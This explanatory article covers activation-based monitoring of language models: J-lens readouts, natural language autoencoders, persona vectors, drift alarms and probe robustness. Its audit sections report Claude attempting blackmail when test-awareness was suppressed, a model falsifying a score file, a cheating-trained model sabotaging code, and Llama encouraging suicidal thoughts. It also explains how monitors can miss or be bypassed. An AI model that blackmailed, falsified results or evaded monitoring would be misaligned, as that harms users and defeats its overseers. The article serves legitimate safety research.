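A full readout of one layer of Llama 3.3 70B would take about 2.2 billion operations per token, or 1.6 percent of what the model uses. Checking for a single word would take about 16,000 operations, the same as a linear probe.

Gurnee and colleagues took readouts at 25 evenly spaced layers of several Claude models. In the first third of the layers, the words are mostly noise. After that, they often name something the model is working on, until the last few layers, where they switch to the next token of the output. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, "21" became the top-ranked word about 71 percent of the way through the layers, "42" followed at about 79 percent, and the answer, "49", appeared only in the final layers. Not all readouts are this clear, and the team warns that some make no sense to them.

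### What a swap adds to a readout

A word can appear in a readout without the model using it, just as the transistors in Jonas and Kording's study varied with the brightness of the screen but did not help set it. To test whether the model used a word, Gurnee and colleagues edited the activations. They measured how much of the state lay along each of two words' patterns, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest unchanged. In the toy model, swapping "spider" and "ant" would turn (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) into (0.9, 0.2, 0.5).

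| What the prompt asked for | Swap | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
| Capital of France | France → China | Paris | Beijing |
| Language most people in France speak | France → China | French | Chinese |
| Continent France is on | France → China | Europe | Asia |
| Language of a Spanish passage | Spanish → French | Spanish | French |
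| Continuation of the Spanish passage | Spanish → French | Spanish text | Spanish text |

The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Since replacing its pattern changes the number of legs in the answer, the later layers must be using that pattern to find the number. In the France swap, a single edit changed all the answers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that it would have changed one answer at most if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, so the answers must depend on a shared representation.

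To test whether the "spider" pattern simply contains a bit of "8", the team compared swapping the unspoken step with swapping the answer at different depths in the model. Swaps of the unspoken step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth, so the model was using the animal before it had the number.

The famous examples are better than average, though. On 50 prompts with one unspoken step, the swap produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a broader test with countries, months, animals and number words, it worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the team doubled the swap's strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words, and most failures occurred when the original word had scored weakly before the swap. Claude may handle small numbers in another way,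 or the lens may have the wrong patterns for them.

### What the word list leaves out

About 25 of these word patterns are active at a typical moment, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. The number of separate ideas is smaller. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words appeared in the readouts at any given point, and one or two in any single layer.

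A small share of the activity can still strongly affect the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues built a fuller pattern for each unspoken step by averaging activations from many prompts that implied it, then split that pattern in two. The part they could express in J-lens words made up 10 to 15 percent of the pattern, but swapping that part alone changed the answer in 61 percent of prompts, compared with 28 percent when they swapped the rest.

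But Claude can do many tasks without the word patterns. The team removed the ten strongest patterns at every token across a band of layers, except those for words Claude was about to write. Claude still wrote fluently, classified the sentiment of texts, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before. Its accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero, and its summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Similarly, when the edit made Claude name the language of the Spanish passage as French, it still went on writing in Spanish.

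Line breaks are a more worrying case for monitoring. Claude can continue a text and start new lines at the right width, which requires tracking how many characters a line contains, yet no numbers appear in the readouts while it does this. If someone asks how long the line is, the numbers appear, and swapping them changes the answer. Claude can therefore use the same information whether or not it appears in the readouts. Gurnee and colleagues accept that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might also bypass the readouts.

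The lens also has patterns only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and an idea with no short name may not appear at all. Because the list has no grammar, the words "blackmail" and "executive", like Chalmers's "kill" and "humans", would fit either a plan to commit blackmail or a decision not to.

### Does Claude have a global workspace?

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work unconsciously and in parallel. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the word patterns play a similar role in Claude, since it can report them, reason with them and use them for many tasks. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

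Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, and Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) are mostly impressed in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, call the finding a landmark. But in a brain, information enters the workspace all at once, which they call ignition, and they think Anthropic has yet to demonstrate this fully. In a later test, the team gave Claude an artificial blend of two country names, and the middle layers did settle sharply on one or the other. Dehaene and Naccache also find 25 concepts a lot compared with the three or four items that people can hold in mind, though they accept that many of the 25 may be facets of one idea. They also point out that a brain keeps its workspace active through loops between regions, whereas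 a language model passes each token through its layers once.

In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that this kind of research has found in language models. They remain unsure about parts of the case for a workspace, and very unsure whether Claude has any subjective experience. Neel Nanda's contribution includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, which is valuable because outsiders can't record Claude's activations.

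To monitor an AI, engineers need to know which kinds of thinking have to pass through these patterns, and Gurnee and colleagues say they can't yet predict that for a new task. Whether "workspace" is the right word for the patterns matters little for monitoring.

### Training one model to describe another's activations

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together to describe activations in whole sentences. Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt to explain an activation, with the activation inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes a description. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, predicts the original numbers from the description alone. The arrangement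 resembles a sparse autoencoder with text in the middle instead of a list of features, and the training error is again the squared difference between the real and rebuilt activations.

The reconstructor learns by adjusting its weights to reduce this error. The verbaliser learns through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn more reward more likely. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and descriptions that lead to smaller errors earn more reward. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like the first and less likely to write descriptions like the third.

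This procedure does not directly reward a description for being true. Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the team first taught both models with summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude was told to read a passage and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" where the passage stopped. The verbaliser therefore learned from the start to write things that sound like a model's thoughts, and the team acknowledges that this introduced unknown biases. After this stage, the reconstructions captured 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised that to between 60 and 80 percent.

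The descriptions also became more informative during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them in five settings where they knew what information an activation should contain, and scores rose for all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as from 83 to 86 percent on a classification test with Opus 4.6. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that the descriptions contain real information, but not that they reveal anything that couldn't be learned from the text.

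The verbaliser and reconstructor could in theory have developed a private code. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the meaning of the words.

Invented details are a bigger problem. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which wasn't in the passage. False claims like this were common, and training didn't make them rarer. A wrong detail from the right period can still help the reconstructor, so the reward doesn't reliably remove it. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than names and quotations, and claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference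 was too noisy to check individual claims.

The method also takes a lot of compute. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Engineers can test a description by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the verbaliser's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The team changed the rabbits in the description to mice, used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to Claude's own activations. When the added difference was strong enough, Claude stopped writing "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked only about half the time and some of the lines were garbled.

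### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to answer specific questions about another model's activations, such as whether they show that the model has noticed it is in a test. The training examples come from conversations where researchers already know the answer, for instance because an instruction told the assistant to talk about quantum mechanics. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Karvonen and colleagues with introducing the idea under that name.

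Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this kind of training to turn their verbalisers into oracles. These outperformed an oracle that had no earlier practice with activations, but a form of practice that needs less compute, reproducing the words that came just before an activation, often worked about as well. Rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 percent in either direction. The oracles also confidently made things up. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names.

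A question also gives the oracle a hint. If a researcher asks whether Claude thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can easily guess "yes". A verbaliser that mentions Russian unprompted has had no such hint, so the team reasonably treats that as stronger evidence.

### What the audits of Claude found

A model has evaluation awareness when it internally represents that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. This can spoil a safety test, because a model may behave better when it expects someone to check. In one test, Anthropic checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer after it learns from emails that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined and wrote nothing about a test, but the verbaliser's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

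Nobody can directly check what Claude believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such descriptions became more or less common when they should. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description showed awareness of a test. They flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. They flagged only two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The rate rose when they added an internal pattern for "being tested" and fell when they subtracted it.

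The comparison with ordinary sessions is the most useful of these checks. Adding the pattern mainly shows that the verbaliser can detect it, and a realistic rewrite also removes exam-like wording that the verbaliser might be picking up. The rates mean little on their own. If each description had a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly mentioning a test, and the errors were independent, sampling 50 descriptions per transcript would flag about 5 percent of transcripts by chance. The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than reading the written reasoning did, and even the descriptions of tokens next to a written statement of suspicion showed no sign of it.

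Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens on a similar blackmail scenario with Sonnet 4.5. "Leverage" appeared as Claude read about the affair, and "fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the prompt. They then switched off the patterns for 28 test-related words and word fragments and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 altered runs and in none of the 180 unaltered ones. This change in behaviour corroborates the readout, which makes the evidence much better than a readout alone. But Claude's awareness was mostly not hidden, since it wrote that it was in a test in 71 percent of the unaltered runs, compared with 3 percent of the altered ones. The edit instead revealed an occasional willingness to commit blackmail. It may also have disturbed more than Claude's recognition of a test, because the deleted patterns included "scenario", "experiment"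 and part of "hypothetical".

The case of the edited score file has weaker support. An evaluator asked Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance, but the model changed the file that recorded the score instead. "Realistic" appeared in the readout as the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. The transcript shows that the model falsified the file. Anthropic takes "realistic" as a likely sign that the model meant the numbers to look plausible, but this interpretation rests on one word, and the researchers present no swap or deletion to test it.

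Researchers have a better idea of what they should find in a model trained to misbehave. One such model was trained on artificial documents about cheating on programming tasks and then learned to cheat during further training, which also led it to sabotage code. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests. At the start of its answers, the readouts contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while those from a clean version of the model contained almost none of them. However, these words were already common after the training on documents, before the model learned to cheat. They may therefore partly reflect the content of the documents, and an engineer who saw them couldn't be sure that the model was about to sabotage anything.

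Anthropic also had AI agents investigate a model with a planted secret goal, to exploit flaws in the system that graded it during training. Agents that could use the verbaliser sometimes found the goal without seeing any training data, and did better than agents without it. Noqta (2026), a secondhand account, gives success rates of 12 to 15 percent, compared with under 3 percent for the alternatives. The choice of layer also mattered, since a verbaliser trained on a later layer revealed some of the model's odd habits but not the reason for them.

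In two other cases, separate evidence supported what the descriptions suggested. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the team to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language, and they found examples when they searched the data. In the other case, engineers had rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph, which uses features instead of descriptions, supported the same explanation.

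### How much does a fluent description prove?

Researchers can check a verbaliser's claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't do the same for its claims about what the model was thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside study, says that if a verbaliser describes a baking recipe as a text about dogs, the description probably doesn't explain what the model was doing. But it doesn't call the description false, because the model might have been representing dogs for some reason. By the same reasoning, a description that sounds right shouldn't be assumed to be true.

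The verbaliser's fluency isn't evidence of accuracy, because it is a language model and would write fluently about almost anything. It may also add its own conclusions. Suppose an activation represents an affair, a shutdown and an email account. The verbaliser is a modified copy of Claude, so it might recognise a well-known safety test from those details and write that Claude suspects a test, even if Claude had not made that connection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely than with a follow-up question, because the verbaliser sees one activation rather than the whole conversation, but they can't rule it out. A good reconstruction score doesn't rule it out either, because a description can contain a false sentence and still lead to a good reconstruction.

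The J-lens leaves less room for invention than a verbaliser, because it multiplies the activation by a fixed table of numbers and always gives the same words for the same activation. But the researchers then have to explain why "realistic" is on the list, and they can make up that explanation.

A description becomes much more convincing when it leads to a prediction that would probably fail if the description were wrong. Finding the mistranslated training examples was good evidence of this kind, because the team had no other reason to expect them and could easily have searched and found nothing. Asking a second language model whether the description sounds plausible is a far weaker test, since that model may produce the same guess from the same clues.

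## What do trends show over a conversation and over training?

Engineers can check whether an internal quantity is changing by measuring it repeatedly and plotting the trend. They can compare measurements across successive tokens, turns of a conversation, checkpoints (copies of a network's weights saved during training) or versions of a model.

| What engineers compare | What the trend may tell them |
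|---|---|
| Tokens within one answer | Whether the answer is likely to be harmful or wrong |
| Turns within one conversation | Whether the model is moving away from its normal behaviour |
| Checkpoints within one training run | When a trait or an ability appeared |
| Versions of a model | Whether an update changed the model, or broke the monitor |

### Measuring a character trait

A persona vector is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, so researchers don't have to collect real examples of the behaviour first.

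Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain the steps. Researchers write pairs of opposite instructions, for instance one that tells the model to be evil and one that tells it to be harmless, and the model produces text under both. A second language model scores each text from 0 to 100, and the researchers keep only coherent texts that express the intended character. They average the activations over the tokens of each group and subtract:

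*v* = mean of evil texts − mean of harmless texts

Suppose a toy model has two activations per layer, which average (0.8, 0.6) in evil texts and (0.2, −0.2) in harmless ones. The persona vector is the difference between these averages, (0.6, 0.8). An engineer can then score a new answer, whose activations average (0.5, 0.5), by using the vector like the weights of a linear probe, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7. The evil texts score 0.96 and the harmless ones −0.04, so the new answer is much closer to the evil ones.

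A trait vector's reliability depends on the texts used to build it. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes vectors for six traits, and the first versions for toxicity and sycophancy did badly when the researchers checked them. Llama had refused many of the requests for toxic text, which left few usable examples, and the scoring model had scored some of the rest incorrectly. Generating more texts and using a better scoring model fixed both problems. Without the check, the researchers could have plotted a smooth trend that measured something other than toxicity.

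### Drifting away from the Assistant

Training also gives a chatbot a default character, which researchers call the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, depart from it. Each model played 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and answered 240 questions as each character under five instructions. The team averaged the activations for each character, then took the mean over all the characters. The Assistant Axis is the average for the model's ordinary answers minus that mean. A higher reading means that the activations look more like those of ordinary answers and less like those of role-play.

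In all three models, a standard statistical method for finding where the characters differ most found a direction similar to the axis, without using information about which character is the default. This makes it less likely that the axis is an accident of how the team defined it.

Lu and colleagues then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The readings stayed in the normal range during help with coding and writing, but fell much lower in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This happened with all three models tested, whichever of the three other models played the user.

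In one conversation, a simulated user in emotional distress grew attached to Llama. The reading declined gradually, and by the end Llama was encouraging suicidal thoughts. The team replayed the user's messages while keeping the reading from falling below a set level, which they call activation capping. This time Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. In tests on role-play jailbreaks, the best version of capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The axis therefore affects, at least in part, what the models do.

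A model's position on the axis seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on a steady drift from turn to turn. The content of that message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. Much of the trend may follow the conversation as it turns to more personal subjects. Readings can also recover. After a prompt told Qwen 3 32B to act as a broker of inside information, a series of practical questions brought its reading back to normal, and the model then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

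A low reading is also only a moderate sign of danger. The team created 2,750 opening exchanges, each with the model in some role, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The correlation between the reading and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so the reading accounts for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Answers near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful.

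Anthropic, where some of the team work, says that monitoring the axis can detect when a model begins to drift. The averages support this for groups of conversations, but they don't show how often an alarm on a single conversation would be wrong. The study also used simulated users, and none of the three models was among the strongest available or wrote out its reasoning before answering.

### An alarm for slow drift

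Suppose a monitor scores each of a model's turns between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm at 0.5. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 never set it off, even though they rise steadily. A simple remedy, which statisticians call CUSUM, is to keep a running total of how far the scores exceed some ordinary level. If that level is 0.15, the total after turn *t* is:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 0.15)

Here *x*ₜ is the score for turn *t*, and the total starts at zero. Whenever the total would fall below zero, the rule resets it to zero, so a long run of low scores can't cancel out a later rise.

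| Turn | Score | Excess over 0.15 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

An engineer who sets the alarm at a total of 0.60 would catch this conversation on the fifth turn.

The same rule also adds up small errors. If a harmless conversation scores 0.18 on every turn, the total grows by 0.03 each time and reaches 0.60 on turn 20. Conversations about grief might well score slightly high throughout because of their subject, and the alarm would then go off in nearly all the long ones.

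Random variation can also set off the alarm. Suppose harmless scores are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of exactly 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The total will then reach 0.60 after about 50 turns on average. If the scores average 0.10 instead, it takes about 2,600 turns. The engineer therefore has to measure the average for harmless conversations, probably separately for coding and for emotional support, and set the ordinary level somewhat above it. A higher level also makes the alarm slower. With a level of 0.25, the total in the example would be only 0.25 after five turns.

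### Following a probe through a model's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so a probe can produce a series of scores, sometimes a long one, before the answer begins. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a series predicts whether the answer will be harmful, using seven open models with 4 to 32 billion weights. Their probes read the activations for the prompt and the reasoning.

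Scores taken from single tokens were too unstable to follow, changing by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores were much steadier when calculated from the highest value that each number inside the probe had reached so far. This method raised the average AUROC across the models and kinds of training data from 0.72 to 0.925. Averaging over the tokens did almost as well, at 0.913.

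The team then described each series with statistics used for share prices, such as its slope, its largest fall, how often it crossed its own average and where it ended. They trained a second classifier on these statistics and compared it with the probe's single overall score in 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 combinations where the single score had an AUROC below 0.70, the second classifier's AUROC was 0.217 higher on average. There was much less room for improvement where the probe already worked well.

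Some of this improvement may come from correcting a bad probe, which doesn't require a trend. On one data set, the probe for the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 4 had an AUROC of 0.307. It ranked harmful answers below harmless ones most of the time, so reversing its scores would give 0.693. A second classifier trained on examples from the same data set reached 0.933, and could have learned the reversal from them. But one trained on a different data set still reached 0.802, so reversal probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

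Chrabąszcz and colleagues were particularly interested in cases where the written reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful. Both the single score and the trend detected only about 40 percent of these cases at a 5 percent false-positive rate. The trend did slightly better in six of eight comparisons, but there were too few cases to show that the difference was real.

The useful part of the trend also depended on the task, so an engineer can't assume that a rising score means the same thing for every kind of failure. For harmful answers, the most useful feature was the level where the score settled, and predictions improved as the model wrote more. For wrong answers in mathematics, the best predictor was how much the score fluctuated, and the first 5 percent of the reasoning gave nearly the best result. A classifier trained on one set of mathematics problems did not improve predictions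 for the five Qwen and Llama models on another set.

### What the training curve can hide

While a model trains, engineers normally watch its loss, the average error in its predictions. The loss usually falls smoothly, but the model's internal changes may be much less smooth. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied how induction heads form. These are parts of the attention step that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen. If a text has mentioned "Anna Kowalczyk" and the model reads "Anna" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Anna" and raises the probability of the name that followed it.

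Induction heads formed within a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump during that period. The change was clearer in how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Researchers had already studied very small models to work out what induction heads do, so Olsson's team knew what to look for.

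In grokking, a network's performance improves abruptly even though its internals change gradually. A small network trained on a limited set of sums soon gets all of them right, but it fails on new sums for a long time before its accuracy on them rises rapidly. Neel Nanda and colleagues explained one such case in 2023. Their network learned addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. It represented numbers as positions on circles, using sines and cosines at a few frequencies, and added them by combining rotations.

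Once they knew this, the researchers could remove those frequencies from the network's calculations at each checkpoint and measure how much worse it did on the training examples. The damage grew steadily long before the network could do new sums, because the new method was already developing alongside the memorised answers. Every activation had been available from the start, but nobody would have known to plot this curve without understanding the mechanism. Researchers don't yet have such an explanation for most of what a large language model learns.

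Persona vectors can show how traits develop over training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour at 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints from its training. They could extract working vectors after 0.22 percent of the first and longest stage of training. The traits may have appeared earlier, because the method works only once the model can write coherent text. The timing differed by trait. The evil vector soon reached its full effect, while the humour vector still had barely any at the end of that first stage.

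Adding an early vector to the finished chatbot's activations still pushed its answers towards the trait. The vectors for evil and sycophancy became less effective only after a later stage in which the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The team found a broadly similar pattern in a second model, Apertus 8B, whose first available checkpoint comes 1.4 percent of the way through training. They conclude that later training adjusts how strongly a model expresses these traits but doesn't create them.

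### From base model to assistant

The J-lens lists words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, and it shows another effect of later training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a finished Claude model with its base model, which has only learned to predict text. In one test, a user mentions taking some Tylenol and adds, "all my pain is gone". The researchers read the activations at the word "is", before the user has asked for anything.

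| Dose in the message | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg, a standard dose | pain, now, feels | safely, safe, maximum |
| 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose | pain, now, feels | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING |

The base model's readouts follow the user's sentence, while the finished model's readouts already contain an assessment of the dose. In nine prompts where the user mentioned a bereavement while asking for practical help, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher in the finished model's readouts while it was still reading the prompt. Both models then wrote sympathetic replies, so someone who compared only the replies could have missed the difference. Anthropic also reports that when the finished model plays another character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" appear in its readouts at the start of each turn.

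The same paper tracked the deception-related words through the training of the model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. The words were already common before the model learned to cheat, became more common once it did, and fell somewhat after safety training. The safety training had made the model behave well in ordinary chats but not in longer programming tasks, so the partial fall matches the partial improvement in behaviour. This is encouraging for the method, but the trend has only three points and comes from one model.

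### Does the measuring direction keep its meaning?

Interpreting a trend line requires assuming that the same number means the same thing at every point. That assumption is fairly safe within one conversation because the weights don't change. But training changes the weights and may also change which direction represents a concept.

Suppose harmful texts give a toy model activations of (1, 0) and harmless ones give (0, 0). A monitor that reads only the first number scores them 1 and 0. After an update, harmful texts give (0.5, 0.87) and harmless ones still give (0, 0). The model distinguishes them as well as before, but the monitor now scores the harmful ones 0.5. An alarm set at 0.6 would miss all of them, and the danger would appear to have halved on a trend line of the monitor's scores.

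Persona vectors change direction during training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared the earliest vectors with those at the end of the first stage using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for random ones. The earliest scored about 0.3. If the finished model's activations moved by 1 along the final direction, a measurement along the earliest vector would show a change of only about 0.3. It would also pick up changes unrelated to the trait. An early vector can therefore be a poor measure of the trait in the finished model even when it can steer that model.

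Engineers can keep the old measuring direction or make a new one for each version of a model, and each choice has a drawback. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), researchers fitted a J-lens to the base version of OLMo 3 7B and applied it unchanged to three later versions. All the readings came from the same lens, but it may have suited the base version best. Fitting a new lens to each version avoids that problem, but then a reading may change because the lens changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) warns that the J-lens averages over positions where a model does very different things, and that some of the effects it averages are noisy.

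### Do probes survive model updates?

Companies often update their models and may leave the old probes in place. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how old probes perform after an update. He trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and whether a request that sounds dangerous really is. He then updated the models in up to twelve ways and ran the unchanged probes on the updated models' activations. He used six layers and five versions of each probe, which gave 2,520 results.

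Some of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run. The others were forms of fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples. Duan fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and QLoRA, which does the same to a quantized model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
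|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9 percent | None |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43 percent | 14 percent |
| LoRA, merged into the model's own weights | −0.038 | 43 percent | 14 percent |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54 percent | 14 percent |

Unlike fine-tuning, which is meant to change a model's outputs, quantization is meant to preserve them, and this probably helps keep the internal directions in place too.

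The probes for private information were the most fragile, and 57 percent of them lost at least 0.05 in AUROC, compared with 8 percent of those for dangerous-sounding requests. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because two of the seven kinds of fine-tuning taught the models to remove private information. Detection could also fall sharply even when AUROC fell only slightly. The median probe for harmful requests lost only 0.024 in AUROC, but at a 1 percent false-positive rate the share of harmful requests it caught fell by 10 percentage points.

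Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before testing them on the updated model. His predictions ranked the losses better than simple averages of other results did, even for kinds of update not used to train the predictor. An engineer with time to recheck only 30 percent of the probes would find up to 38 percentage points more of the serious failures this way. The advantage was much smaller on a new model, but the study included only two models, so Duan could train the predictor on only one.

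Most of the failed probes could be repaired with little effort. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the translated activations. In a smaller set of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this worked in all of them by Duan's standard, which required only recovering half of the loss or getting back above 0.70. The results were often better. Probes for private information returned to an AUROC of about 0.86, the same as before the update. Retraining a probe on the new activations also recovered nearly all of the loss, so the models still represented what the probes were trained to detect, but in a different direction.

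The repair requires the old model or a stored recording of its activations. It could also hide a real change. If an update makes a model more sycophantic on every prompt, a map that makes the new activations resemble the old ones may remove that difference and leave the repaired trend line flat. Engineers can guard against this by testing the repaired monitor on new examples with known labels. Both of Duan's models are small, and the study doesn't explain why some directions move more than others.

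### Sudden changes, rare events and unmeasured quantities

Slow-drift alarms are poor at catching abrupt changes. With the running total described above, a single turn that scores 0.6 adds only 0.45 and raises no alarm, although it would cross the ordinary threshold of 0.5. The prompt about inside information moved Qwen far from the Assistant in the very first turn, before there was any trend to follow. Similarly, when an ability appears between two checkpoints during training, engineers learn about it only afterwards. Saving checkpoints more often shortens this delay but takes more storage.

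Rare events are also hard to see in an average. Suppose a company plots the mean score of a million exchanges each day, and ten of them score 0.9 instead of the usual 0.1. The mean rises by only 0.000008, which nobody would notice. Plotting the highest scores would help, but most of them would come from unusual, harmless exchanges if those were more common than real attacks.

A flat line shows only that one measurement stayed the same. The model may have changed in other ways, or training may have made it better at controlling the activations that the monitor reads. Lu and colleagues suspect that their 275 characters leave out some dimensions of personality, and a model could move along one of those without changing its position on the Assistant Axis. Engineers who keep the checkpoints and the texts can plot a new quantity once someone thinks of it, but by then the model may have been in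 use for months.

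## Does a record of activity amount to a record of beliefs and goals?

Probes and feature logs can show that a model is representing fraud, but usually not whether it believes that someone has committed fraud or intends to commit it. Chalmers uses the standard philosophical name for stances like these, propositional attitudes. In thought logging, a second system would take the facts about an AI's computation and list its most important attitudes as they arise. Chalmers expects this to take decades. His example is a chess program, whose log might look like this:

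| Kind of entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Goal | I win this game |
| Judgement, 80 percent confident | If I move my queen to f8, I will win |
| Goal | I move my queen to f8 |
| Action | I move my queen to f8 |

Anyone who reads this log can tell why the queen moved and predict that the program would have played something else if it had rated the move a blunder. They couldn't do either from a feature log containing "queen", "f8" and "winning".

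### What a list of concepts leaves out

A list of concepts can't separate "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans", because it doesn't show how the concepts fit together. Even a log of complete statements would leave out the system's attitude to each one. Take the statement "The server shuts down tonight":

| Attitude | What the system might do |
|---|---|
| Belief | Save its work before tonight |
| Goal | Try to shut the server down |
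| Supposition | Work out what a shutdown would affect, then drop the idea |

In Chalmers's lending example, an AI may believe that lenders often refuse loans to a certain group, which could be true and useful to know, or it may have the goal of refusing loans to that group.

No log could list every attitude. Someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests listing only active attitudes, the most significant ones, or those that match a search. He would also like the log to link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it, and to the mechanisms responsible.

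### Active and standing attitudes

People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while they are asleep. Philosophers call this a dispositional belief, as opposed to an occurrent one, which is active at the time. In a neural network, Chalmers says, activations would encode occurrent attitudes and weights would encode dispositional ones. A log of activity therefore misses most of what a model believes at any moment. While Llama writes a recipe, its activations may contain nothing about France, but it will still name the capital if asked.

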